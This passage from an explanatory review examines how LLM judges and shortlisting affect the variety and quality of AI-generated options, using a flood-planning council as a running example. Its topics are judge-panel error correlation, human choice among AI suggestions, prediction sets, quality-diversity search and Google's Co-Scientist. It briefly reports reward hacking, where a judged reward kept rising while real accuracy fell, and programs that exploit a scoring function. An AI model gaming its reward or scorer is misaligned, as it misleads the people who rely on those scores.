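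Later work on training found the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than one evaluator, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the limit mathematically. Averaging cancels only the part of the error on which judges differ. The part they share remains, and disagreement between the judges does not reveal it.

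If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges join, the number can't exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

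The panel was barely ahead of its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and behind on the other two (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because the best judge on each dataset is known only from the results. Qwen3-32B was best on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so someone choosing in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

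Newer models are more accurate but seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

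The leading models' errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the small models. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the added independence didn't always improve accuracy. On the main dataset, a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a second dataset about safety, with 71.3%. The paper's introduction describes mixed panels as the most accurate in general, but its results support this only for the second dataset.

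These studies measured accuracy, and a panel that chooses better plans could still produce a less varied shortlist. Suppose true quality and each judge's individual errors vary by the same amount, and every judge overrates levee plans by half a standard deviation of its own scores. As in the earlier example, one judge's top five from a pool of 100, split evenly between levee and wetlands plans, would be about 26% wetlands plans. A large panel averages away the individual errors, so its scores are less spread out. The same bias then equals 0.71 standard deviations of the panel's scores, and the wetlands share falls to about 18%. The selected plans would be better on average because the panel measures quality more precisely, but the panel would also apply the shared bias more consistently.

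A panel might protect variety better if each judge nominated one plan for the shortlist, because disagreements between judges would add plans instead of cancelling out. But if the judges were as correlated as the three leading models, the council might still get several versions of the same levee plan.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have had people label the kinds of plan in a pool and then compared the pool's variety with that of a judge's shortlist. The closest results concern training, and they suggest that another model's labels would be a poor substitute for people's. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems by different approaches, using a Qwen judge to decide which approaches were different. Variety fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to a GPT judge that was not used in training.

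A direct test could use 50 planning problems with 100 plans each. As in the test suggested earlier for training methods, people would group the plans by the decisions that matter and engineers would rate their soundness, all without seeing the judges' scores. Each judge would then pick five plans per problem. Comparing these shortlists with random sets of five would show how much variety the judge removes, and comparing them with the engineers' top five would show how much of that loss comes from rejecting weak plans.

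Fifty problems could reveal a fairly modest bias. At the rates calculated earlier for two equally common and equally good types of plan, random shortlists would leave out a given type in one or two of the 50 cases, while shortlists from a judge biased against that type by half a standard deviation would leave it out in ten or eleven. Researchers could also use the same pools to compare single judges with panels, scoring plans separately with comparing them directly, and judges that resemble the generator with judges that don't.

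An easier way to start would be to use Jiang and colleagues' 750 answers, which already have 25 human ratings each. Someone would only need to label the main idea in each answer, then compare the ideas in each judge's top five with those in the raters' top five. The researchers drew every answer from a different cluster, so the pools would be more varied than usual. Many of the requests are also for slogans or jokes instead of plans. But the comparison would give a first indication of whether judges discard kinds of answer that people would have kept.

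## Experiments with people who choose among several options

Even if the learned judge works well and the council receives five plans that really differ, the council may decide no better than it would have with one. Experiments on this question have mostly used short tasks, such as writing a story or naming the object in a photograph. They have also measured different outcomes, and more options can improve one while worsening another. These outcomes include the quality of the result, the share of correct answers, how often people catch the AI's mistakes, and how satisfied they are.

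### One AI idea or up to five

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without help. A second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

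The table shows changes relative to the group without help. "Usefulness" covers how well a story suits its audience and how likely it is to become a published book. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between a story and the average of the other stories in its group.

| Outcome | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
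| Similarity | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The AI ideas mainly improved the stories of people who scored low on a short creativity test. Access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, while the most creative writers gained very little. Writers with AI ideas did not rate their own stories significantly higher than the other writers did, so researchers might have missed the improvement if they had only asked writers whether the ideas helped.

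The loss of variety is larger than it looks, because similarity scores in the group without help covered a range of only 8.1 points. Offering people one idea raised similarity by 11% of that range, and offering up to five raised it by 9%. Offering more ideas improved individual stories but did little to stop them becoming alike. One likely reason is that all the ideas came from the same model. Another is that people who could have five ideas asked for only 2.55 on average.

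The same could happen to cities along a river. If they all consult one model, each may get a better flood plan than it would have written alone, but the plans may all be very similar.

### Ideas passed from person to person

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found that AI ideas increased variety. Their 844 volunteers gave 3,414 answers. For each answer, a volunteer ranked example ideas by creativity and then proposed a creative use for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe. In the control group, all six examples came from earlier participants. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, which appeared with or without an AI label.

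Seeing AI ideas had no detectable effect on the creativity of individual answers, as scored by a language model trained on human ratings. Collective variety, measured by the median embedding distance between all the ideas in a group, was higher when people saw many AI examples. The effect size, Cliff's delta, is the chance that a value from one group is larger than a value from the other, minus the chance that it is smaller. It was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, so values from the groups with many AI examples were larger in about 63% to 66% of comparisons. With only a few AI examples, the effect was at most 0.11.

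Each new idea also became an example for the next participants, in chains of 20. In the control group, ideas grew more alike along the chain: the distance between them (multiplied by 100) fell by 0.39 points per step, or about 7 points over a whole chain. With many AI examples, the change per step was 0.53 to 0.57 points higher, enough to stop the decline.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their control groups were so different. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, so they had no shared source to copy, while the aided writers had GPT-4. In the second experiment, the control group was already copying earlier participants, and the AI examples interrupted that. A council whose members have discussed levees with each other for months is more like this second group, so outside ideas could widen its thinking even if they all come from one model.

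### Lists of answers with a guarantee

In both of these experiments, people used AI ideas to write something of their own. Research on *prediction sets* is closer to choosing from a shortlist. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the correct one in at least a stated share of cases, such as 95%. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, uses examples with known answers to find a cutoff that the model's score for the correct answer exceeds at least that often, then lists every answer that scores above it.

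*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these lists on 450 people in a preregistered trial with three tasks. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set, which was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the correct answer about equally often.

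The table gives the differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

| Task | Three answers vs no help | Prediction set vs no help | Prediction set vs three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Prediction sets helped, but partly because they were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers. In an analysis that was not preregistered, their advantage was greatest when they contained a single answer. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from cases in which the model's confidence was high enough that people were given only one option.

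People also did little to correct the model. On the emotion task, they chose from the prediction set 92% of the time and were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the model's top answer. On the photograph task, for objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help.

A council can't get this kind of guarantee for flood plans. The method needs many past cases with known correct answers, and the new cases have to resemble them. Nobody has recorded the correct plan for many comparable rivers, so no data would support a claim that five plans have a 95% chance of including the best.

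People can have a valid guarantee and still not know how to choose from the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined. For example, the two answers in a set could be equally likely, or one could be ten times as likely as the other. Someone weighing the consequences of a mistake would need to know which.

### When longer lists help

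In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) used a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 images with no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence in each answer. Everyone could search for labels that weren't on the screen. The researchers had altered most of the images with blur or effects such as snow and frost, which made the model much less reliable.

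Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. These averages hide large differences between kinds of image:

| Images | Average size of prediction set | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
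| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

(The paper's text gives an average of 2.6 for the first row, but its table and figure captions give 8.)

On easy altered images, the model's first answer was always right, so extra options only gave people more chances to choose a wrong label. On hard altered images, the first answer was almost always wrong, and people did better with a prediction set. People did better with ten answers than with one only in the group with shorter sets, where the ten included the correct label for 60% of the images. In the group with longer sets, the ten answers included it for only 20%, and people did worse than with a single answer. The prediction sets contained the correct label for 90% of the images in both groups, but people chose it only about half the time.

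For the flood council, this suggests that several plans can be worth the extra reading when the model's top choice is likely to be wrong and the list is likely to include a good plan, though the council still has to recognise it.

Harder cases usually get longer prediction sets, so comparing long and short sets can't show whether length itself does harm. Cresswell and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty on the emotion task by keeping the same model and lengthening the sets from 2.49 to 2.77 answers on average. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

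*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) provides better evidence. The researchers collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people and tested each image with every prediction set their method could produce for it. Among images of similar difficulty, when the set contained the correct label, people were more accurate with shorter sets, except on very easy images.

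### Removing the option to reject the list

The same experiment tested whether people should be free to choose labels outside the prediction set. Participants had to choose from the set in the strict version, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and then choose any remaining label. People were more accurate under the strict version at every competitive setting of the guarantee. Without help they were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the model, so they often rejected a prediction set that they should have trusted.

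People who must choose from a strict list cannot answer correctly when it omits the correct answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harm if someone would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Suppose that, in 100 cases, a strict list turns 15 wrong answers into right ones and six right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rises by nine percentage points, but the harm rate is 6%. The researchers developed a way to keep harm below a limit the designer chooses, and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies with people.

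These results give little reason to remove the council's "none of these" option. Each image had a known correct label, and the model was better than people at finding it. But the council's choice depends partly on what residents value, and a judge may already have removed the plan they would have wanted. Higher accuracy under the strict version also doesn't show that people had more control, since they had fewer ways to act on their own judgment.

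### Catching a bad recommendation

A second option may help people notice that the first is wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's recommended answers, 15 of which were correct. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw another person's answers. Depending on the group, these agreed with the AI's 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

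People with a second opinion followed the AI's wrong answers less often. The effect grew from d = 0.26 in the group with the most agreement to 0.44 in the group with the least. But people with a second opinion also rejected more of the AI's right answers, with effects of 0.14 to 0.22. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The second effect was smaller, but it applied to three times as many reviews. For example, if people become 15 percentage points less likely to follow the AI on the five reviews it gets wrong, they gain 0.75 correct answers on average. But they lose the same amount if they also become five points less likely to follow it on the 15 it gets right. A second plan from a weaker source could therefore make the council more sceptical without improving its decisions.

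A second experiment, with 516 people, varied whether the second opinion was described as coming from a person or from another AI model. The stated source did not significantly affect how much people relied on the first AI. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups with second opinions than in the group without them.

The third experiment had 336 participants, and people in two of its three groups could request a second opinion. The results for everyone followed much the same pattern as before. People who asked at least once relied less on wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than the main comparisons because people chose whether to ask. It gives some support to letting the council request alternatives when a plan worries it, though a council that sees nothing wrong with the first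 plan may never ask.

### Too many options

*Choice overload* is the idea that having more options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was almost exactly zero, but results varied considerably between studies. This could mean that the number of options hardly matters, or that more options help in some settings and do harm in others. The researchers identified several conditions that may be necessary for overload, but none that was enough to produce it.

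*Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 observations from 7,202 people and reached firmer conclusions about when overload occurs. It identified four factors that reliably change the effect of a large assortment: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how uncertain people are about their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve. The two analyses differ less on the average effect than on whether anyone can predict overload in a particular case.

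The later analysis gives the flood council reason to worry about overload, since its plans are complex and its members may not know how they would trade one neighbourhood's safety against another's. The council also has to explain its decision to the public. Having to justify a choice was the only factor that increased overload in a set of 2009 experiments by Scheibehenne's team, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Most of the experiments showed no overload.

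This is a weak reason to cut a shortlist from five plans to three, because much of the debate concerns large assortments and lower satisfaction doesn't have to mean a worse decision. In their image experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked people what they would pay to use the same kind of help again. The average offers were $1.70 for one answer, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a prediction set, but these had raised people's earnings by only $0.86, $0.88 and $0.98 compared with no help. People overvalued all three, and their offers barely reflected which had helped them most.

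### Order, recommendations and near-copies

People may also favour the options listed first. In the image experiment, the longer lists started with the answers the model was most confident in. Of 26 people shown prediction sets who said they trusted the AI, half reported concentrating on the top suggestions. This is only weak evidence of an order effect, because nobody saw the same list in a different order.

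The evidence that a single recommendation can mislead people is stronger. On the two groups of hard altered images, the model's top answer was right 0% and 10% of the time. People who saw this answer were right 17% and 41% of the time, compared with 24% and 52% for people without help. But they saw only this answer, so the result can't show how much a "recommended" label on one of five plans would influence a council.

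Near-copies could also mislead a council into counting four versions of a levee plan as four votes for levees. Lu and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because people who saw a second opinion that agreed with the AI did not follow the AI more often than people who saw no second opinion. But it is easier to see that two one-word answers agree than that two ten-page plans propose the same levee.

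None of these experiments tested whether people notice such copies, and none asked people to choose among complete plans. To rely less on members noticing copies, the council's staff could put all the versions of one levee under a single heading, shuffle the headings for each member, and hold back the judge's ranking until every member has written down a first choice.

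## Working systems that generate, score and shortlist candidates

Some working systems sort similar candidates into groups, as the council's staff could do by hand. Their developers mostly want a better research idea, a faster program or a cheaper power grid, and they keep variety because it helps the search. Each system has a step that limits how far the highest-scoring candidates can crowd out the rest, and the flood council could still use these steps for its shortlist.

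### Removing copies before ranking

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) tested a simple pipeline for generating research ideas in natural language processing. A language model writes many more ideas than needed, software removes duplicates, a language model ranks the rest, and experts review ideas from the top of the ranking.

Removing duplicates before the ranking matters even if the judge has no bias. Suppose a pool contains 60 versions of one levee plan and five versions of an equally good wetlands plan, and the judge makes an independent error on each version. On average, the highest-scoring levee version will score about 2.3 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.2 for the highest-scoring wetlands version. The levee plan has this advantage only because it has more versions. The advantage disappears if the software first keeps one random version of each plan, but not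 if it keeps the highest-scoring version.

The software also has to identify duplicates correctly. A cutoff on embedding similarity could delete one of two plans that differ only in which side of the river gets the levee.

In the study, more than 100 researchers wrote ideas of their own and reviewed human and machine ideas without knowing which were which. They judged the machine's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. Novelty doesn't guarantee variety, though, because ten ideas can each be new to the field and still resemble each other. The paper also acknowledges that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposes a follow-up in which researchers carry out the ideas.

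### Keeping the best plan of each kind

Removing copies does nothing about a judge that prefers one kind of plan to another. Suppose ten flood plans remain, all different, with these scores out of ten:

| Plan | Kind | Score | Plain top five | Best of each kind, plus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levee | 9.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Levee | 8.9 | Yes | Yes (extra place) |
| 3 | Levee | 8.8 | Yes | No |
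| 4 | Wetlands | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Levee | 8.5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Levee | 8.3 | No | No |
| 7 | Wetlands | 8.0 | No | No |
| 8 | Buyouts | 7.7 | No | Yes |
| 9 | Buyouts | 7.2 | No | No |
| 10 | Channel | 5.9 | No | Yes |

The five highest-scoring plans are four levees and one wetlands plan. Taking the best plan of each kind instead gives the council a levee, a wetlands plan, a buyout plan and the channel, and the fifth place goes to the highest-scoring plan left. If plans of the same kind count as identical and plans of different kinds as completely different, the effective number rises from 1.65 to 3.8. The average score falls from 8.78 to 8.04, mostly because of the channel.

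A judge's bias for or against one kind of plan now has little effect. If the judge has overrated every levee plan by a full point, the same four plans still win their groups. Only the extra place would change, because plan 2's corrected score would be 7.9, lower than the score of plan 7, the second wetlands plan.

The drawback is that every kind of plan gets a place on the shortlist, however bad its best example is. A minimum score of 6 would exclude the channel, but it would also reintroduce the judge's bias. It would be safer to have engineers check the low-scoring plans.

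*MAP-Elites*, a search algorithm from 2015, applies this rule on a large scale. It divides the possible candidates into cells and stores the best one found in each. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses it to search for better document-retrieval algorithms, a new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than the one already there. *GAE* (2026) gives a measure of the whole collection, the *QD-score* (for quality and diversity):

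QD = Σ f(best candidate in cell c)

Here f is the score, and the sum runs over all occupied cells. If each kind of plan is a cell, the list with all four kinds has a QD-score of 9.1 + 8.6 + 7.7 + 5.9 = 31.3. The plain top five has a QD-score of 9.1 + 8.6 = 17.7, because only the best of its four levees counts.

### AlphaEvolve and separate populations

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for discovering algorithms, draws on the same idea. A language model rewrites an existing program, automatic tests score the result, and a database stores good programs as starting points for later rounds. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), such systems repeat this cycle hundreds to thousands of times. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites and separate populations only briefly, as inspirations. OpenEvolve,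 which follows the same approach, has explicit rules for both.

Separate populations, called *islands*, prevent one successful program from taking over. If the search always started from the best program, that program's descendants would soon fill the database and the search would stall. Each new program stays on its parent's island and competes only there. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 algorithms on five islands by default, and at fixed intervals transfers the best program on an island to neighbouring islands.

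The council could start one island with a levee plan and another with a wetlands plan, improve both for several rounds, and take the best plan from each. A judge that scored levee plans higher could eliminate the wetlands plan only if migration or rewriting brought a levee plan to its island. But islands separate only lines of descent, so they could all end up with levee plans, just as ensemble members trained separately on the same data can end up alike.

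*CodeEvolve* (2025) tests a similar system with parts removed or changed. The system surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only when it used MAP-Elites. It also needed some migration between islands, but too much migration reduced diversity. The tests measured the best program found, so they suggest that keeping variety can improve even a search for a single best program. They didn't measure whether the stored programs would give a person a useful choice.

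Which candidates compete with each other depends on how the system defines its cells. RankEvolve sorts programs by length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. Sorted this way, a two-page levee plan and a ten-page levee plan could each get a place. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model to assess both the quality and the diversity of creative writing. Its search covered more of the chosen range with good texts than methods without a diversity goal did, and people's assessments agreed reasonably well with the model's. A model could similarly assign flood plans to cells using the council's list of decisions, but if it mistook a wetlands plan for a levee plan, the wetlands plan would have to beat the best levee plan to keep a place.

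A false claim can also do more harm when each cell keeps only one plan, because a plan that wins its cell on a false claim shuts out every accurate plan of the same kind. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second agent to keep programs that exploit the scoring function out of the database. Flood plans would need a similar check before selection.

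### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist writes and ranks research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. The article appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). The main version of the system ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, though the design works with newer ones.

A scientist states a research goal, and several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, work on it in repeated rounds:

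1. The Generation agent reads the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes hypotheses.
2. The Reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty, and filters out flawed ones.
3. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can group related ones and remove duplicates.
4. The Ranking agent runs a tournament between pairs of hypotheses.
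5. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately moving away from existing ones.
6. The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. At the end, it writes an overview for the scientist.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200 points. The expected chance that A beats B is

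1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser. For the leading hypotheses, the model simulates a scientific debate before it picks a winner. In tests, this almost eliminated its tendency to favour whichever hypothesis came second.

Co-Scientist gives variety some protection because it is more likely to match a hypothesis with a similar one. In a standard Elo system, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses. If levee plans were matched only with each other, and wetlands plans likewise, the best plans of both kinds would rise, and each group would keep an average of 1200 points however much the judge favored levees. The judge's bias would affect those averages only through matches between the two kinds. If levee plans won 64% of matches against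 equally good wetlands plans, those matches would tend to push the two groups 100 points apart. Co-Scientist includes matches between unlike hypotheses, so the protection is only partial.

Feedback from the Meta-review agent could narrow the pool. If reviews kept criticising wetlands plans for using too much land, that criticism would enter the Generation agent's instructions, and the agent might stop proposing those plans. The judge's preferences would then shape the pool without retraining. Several features work against this narrowing. The Generation agent uses the feedback selectively and looks for areas that earlier hypotheses haven't covered. The Evolution agent adds new hypotheses without replacing the old ones.

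### What the scientists received

At the end of a run, the scientist gets a ranked list and an overview that suggests research areas and experiments. In one test, the goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory tests. An expert spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final review took about three hours. Choosing five candidates from 30 conveys up to 17 bits of information, compared with 2.3 bits for choosing one plan from five.

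Three of the five drugs inhibited leukaemia cells. The five included two statins, cerivastatin and pravastatin, of which only cerivastatin had a clear effect. A rule that allowed one drug per class might have kept pravastatin instead. Grouping can therefore discard good candidates when members of a group differ in ways that nobody has discovered yet.

Another test looked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked in several types of leukaemia cell. Co-Scientist had predicted that KIRA6 would work especially well on a cell line called MOLM-13, but inhibiting those cells by half took almost ten times the concentration needed for the non-leukaemia control cells. In a different leukaemia line, it took only an eighteenth of the control concentration. The drug was worth testing even though the main argument for it failed,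 which is a reason not to discard candidates over small differences in how convincing their arguments look.

### What the evaluations measured

Most of Google's evaluations measure quality. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses got higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, but the system assigns those ratings itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cautions that tournaments and reviewer agents "all reduce to one model grading another". Gottweis and colleagues therefore also checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is evidence that the tournament works on questions with one correct answer, but the council's question doesn't have one.

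Experts also compared Co-Scientist with three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 out of 4. But four systems ranked at random would each average 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals, so the result could easily be due to chance.

There is even less evidence on variety. Gottweis and colleagues tested the Proximity agent by checking whether hypotheses it rated as similar also had similar quality scores, and found that they did. This barely tests whether the agent makes the scientist's list more varied, because a levee plan and a wetlands plan can be equally good. A more useful test would compare the lists Co-Scientist produces with and without the agent.

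The laboratory results are better evidence of quality because they don't depend on a model's opinion. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) has since extended this approach by connecting Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that makes new materials. But the leukaemia tests covered drugs that both the ranking and the experts had favoured, so we can't tell from them whether better drugs were ranked lower.

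Few reports on systems of this kind compare the shortlist with the pool, and many come from the developer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the Co-Scientist study and employs many of its authors. Google has published the agents' prompts and pseudocode but not the full source code, so outsiders can't easily rerun the system. Developers could help by releasing every hypothesis from a few runs, with its rating, so that outsiders could compare the 30 top-ranked drugs with random sets of 30. This would be a first check for a risk that Gottweis and colleagues raise, that such systems could make research directions more uniform.

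### Setting a cost limit, then looking for different plans

Planners had a way to produce different plans long before language models. *Funplex* (2024) cites a 1982 paper that illustrates *modelling to generate alternatives* with a land-use problem, and researchers now use the method widely for energy systems. It starts with an ordinary search for the cheapest plan:

C* = min f(x), over all feasible plans x

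where f(x) is the cost of plan x. The planner then decides how much extra cost is acceptable, as a fraction ε called the *slack*, and solves a second problem:

maximise d(x), subject to x being feasible and f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · C*

Here d(x) measures how different the plan is from those already found, or how far it goes in a chosen direction, such as using more wetlands. *G-ORACLE* (2026) explains that most versions repeat the second step with different directions.

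Suppose the city needs ten units of flood protection. A unit costs $10 million from levees and $11 million from wetlands, so the cheapest plan uses only levees and costs $100 million. Each unit moved to wetlands adds $1 million. With a slack of 5%, a plan can cost up to $105 million, so up to five units can come from wetlands. With a slack of 10%, all ten can. A search for the lowest cost alone would never include wetlands, even though the price difference could easily be an error in the estimates.

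*Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) found similarly large changes in a model of future energy supply. In one alternative, plants that turn coal into gas before burning it had a 30% market share in 2050 with a slack of 2%, and 60% with a slack of 5%. But more slack often just pushed the model further towards the same technologies. In a search aimed at solar power, solar could reach 18% with a slack of only 2%. A council that wants different kinds of plan should therefore search in several directions before it raises the cost limit.

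How much slack to accept is a value judgment. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) used 5% and notes that people may have reasons to prefer a more expensive plan. *G-ORACLE* cites a study that used such plans to show trade-offs between cost and fairness to different regions. This resembles the council's problem of deciding which neighbourhood should bear the burden.

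A set of near-optimal plans can also save the council some debate. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) describes *must-haves*, which are investments that every near-optimal plan includes, and *must-avoids*, which no near-optimal plan includes. If every affordable plan includes strengthening the same pumping station, the council can approve that work and concentrate on the other decisions.

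The same approach works with a judge's scores. If the council accepts plans within 1.5 points of the best of the ten, eight qualify, and they include levees, wetlands and buyouts. The council could then choose the three that differ most from each other, regardless of score. Removing a one-point bias towards levees would change the cutoff, but the same three kinds would still qualify.

Energy researchers can sometimes map all the near-optimal plans, which would let them check how much of the range a shortlist covers. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) did this with a slack of 10%, and warns that other versions of the method often produce only a handful of alternatives and may miss important ones. The mapping works because any blend of two near-optimal plans in the paper's model is also feasible and near-optimal. This could hold for the areas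 of wetland and lengths of levee in a flood plan, but not for the channel, because half a channel carries no water around the city.
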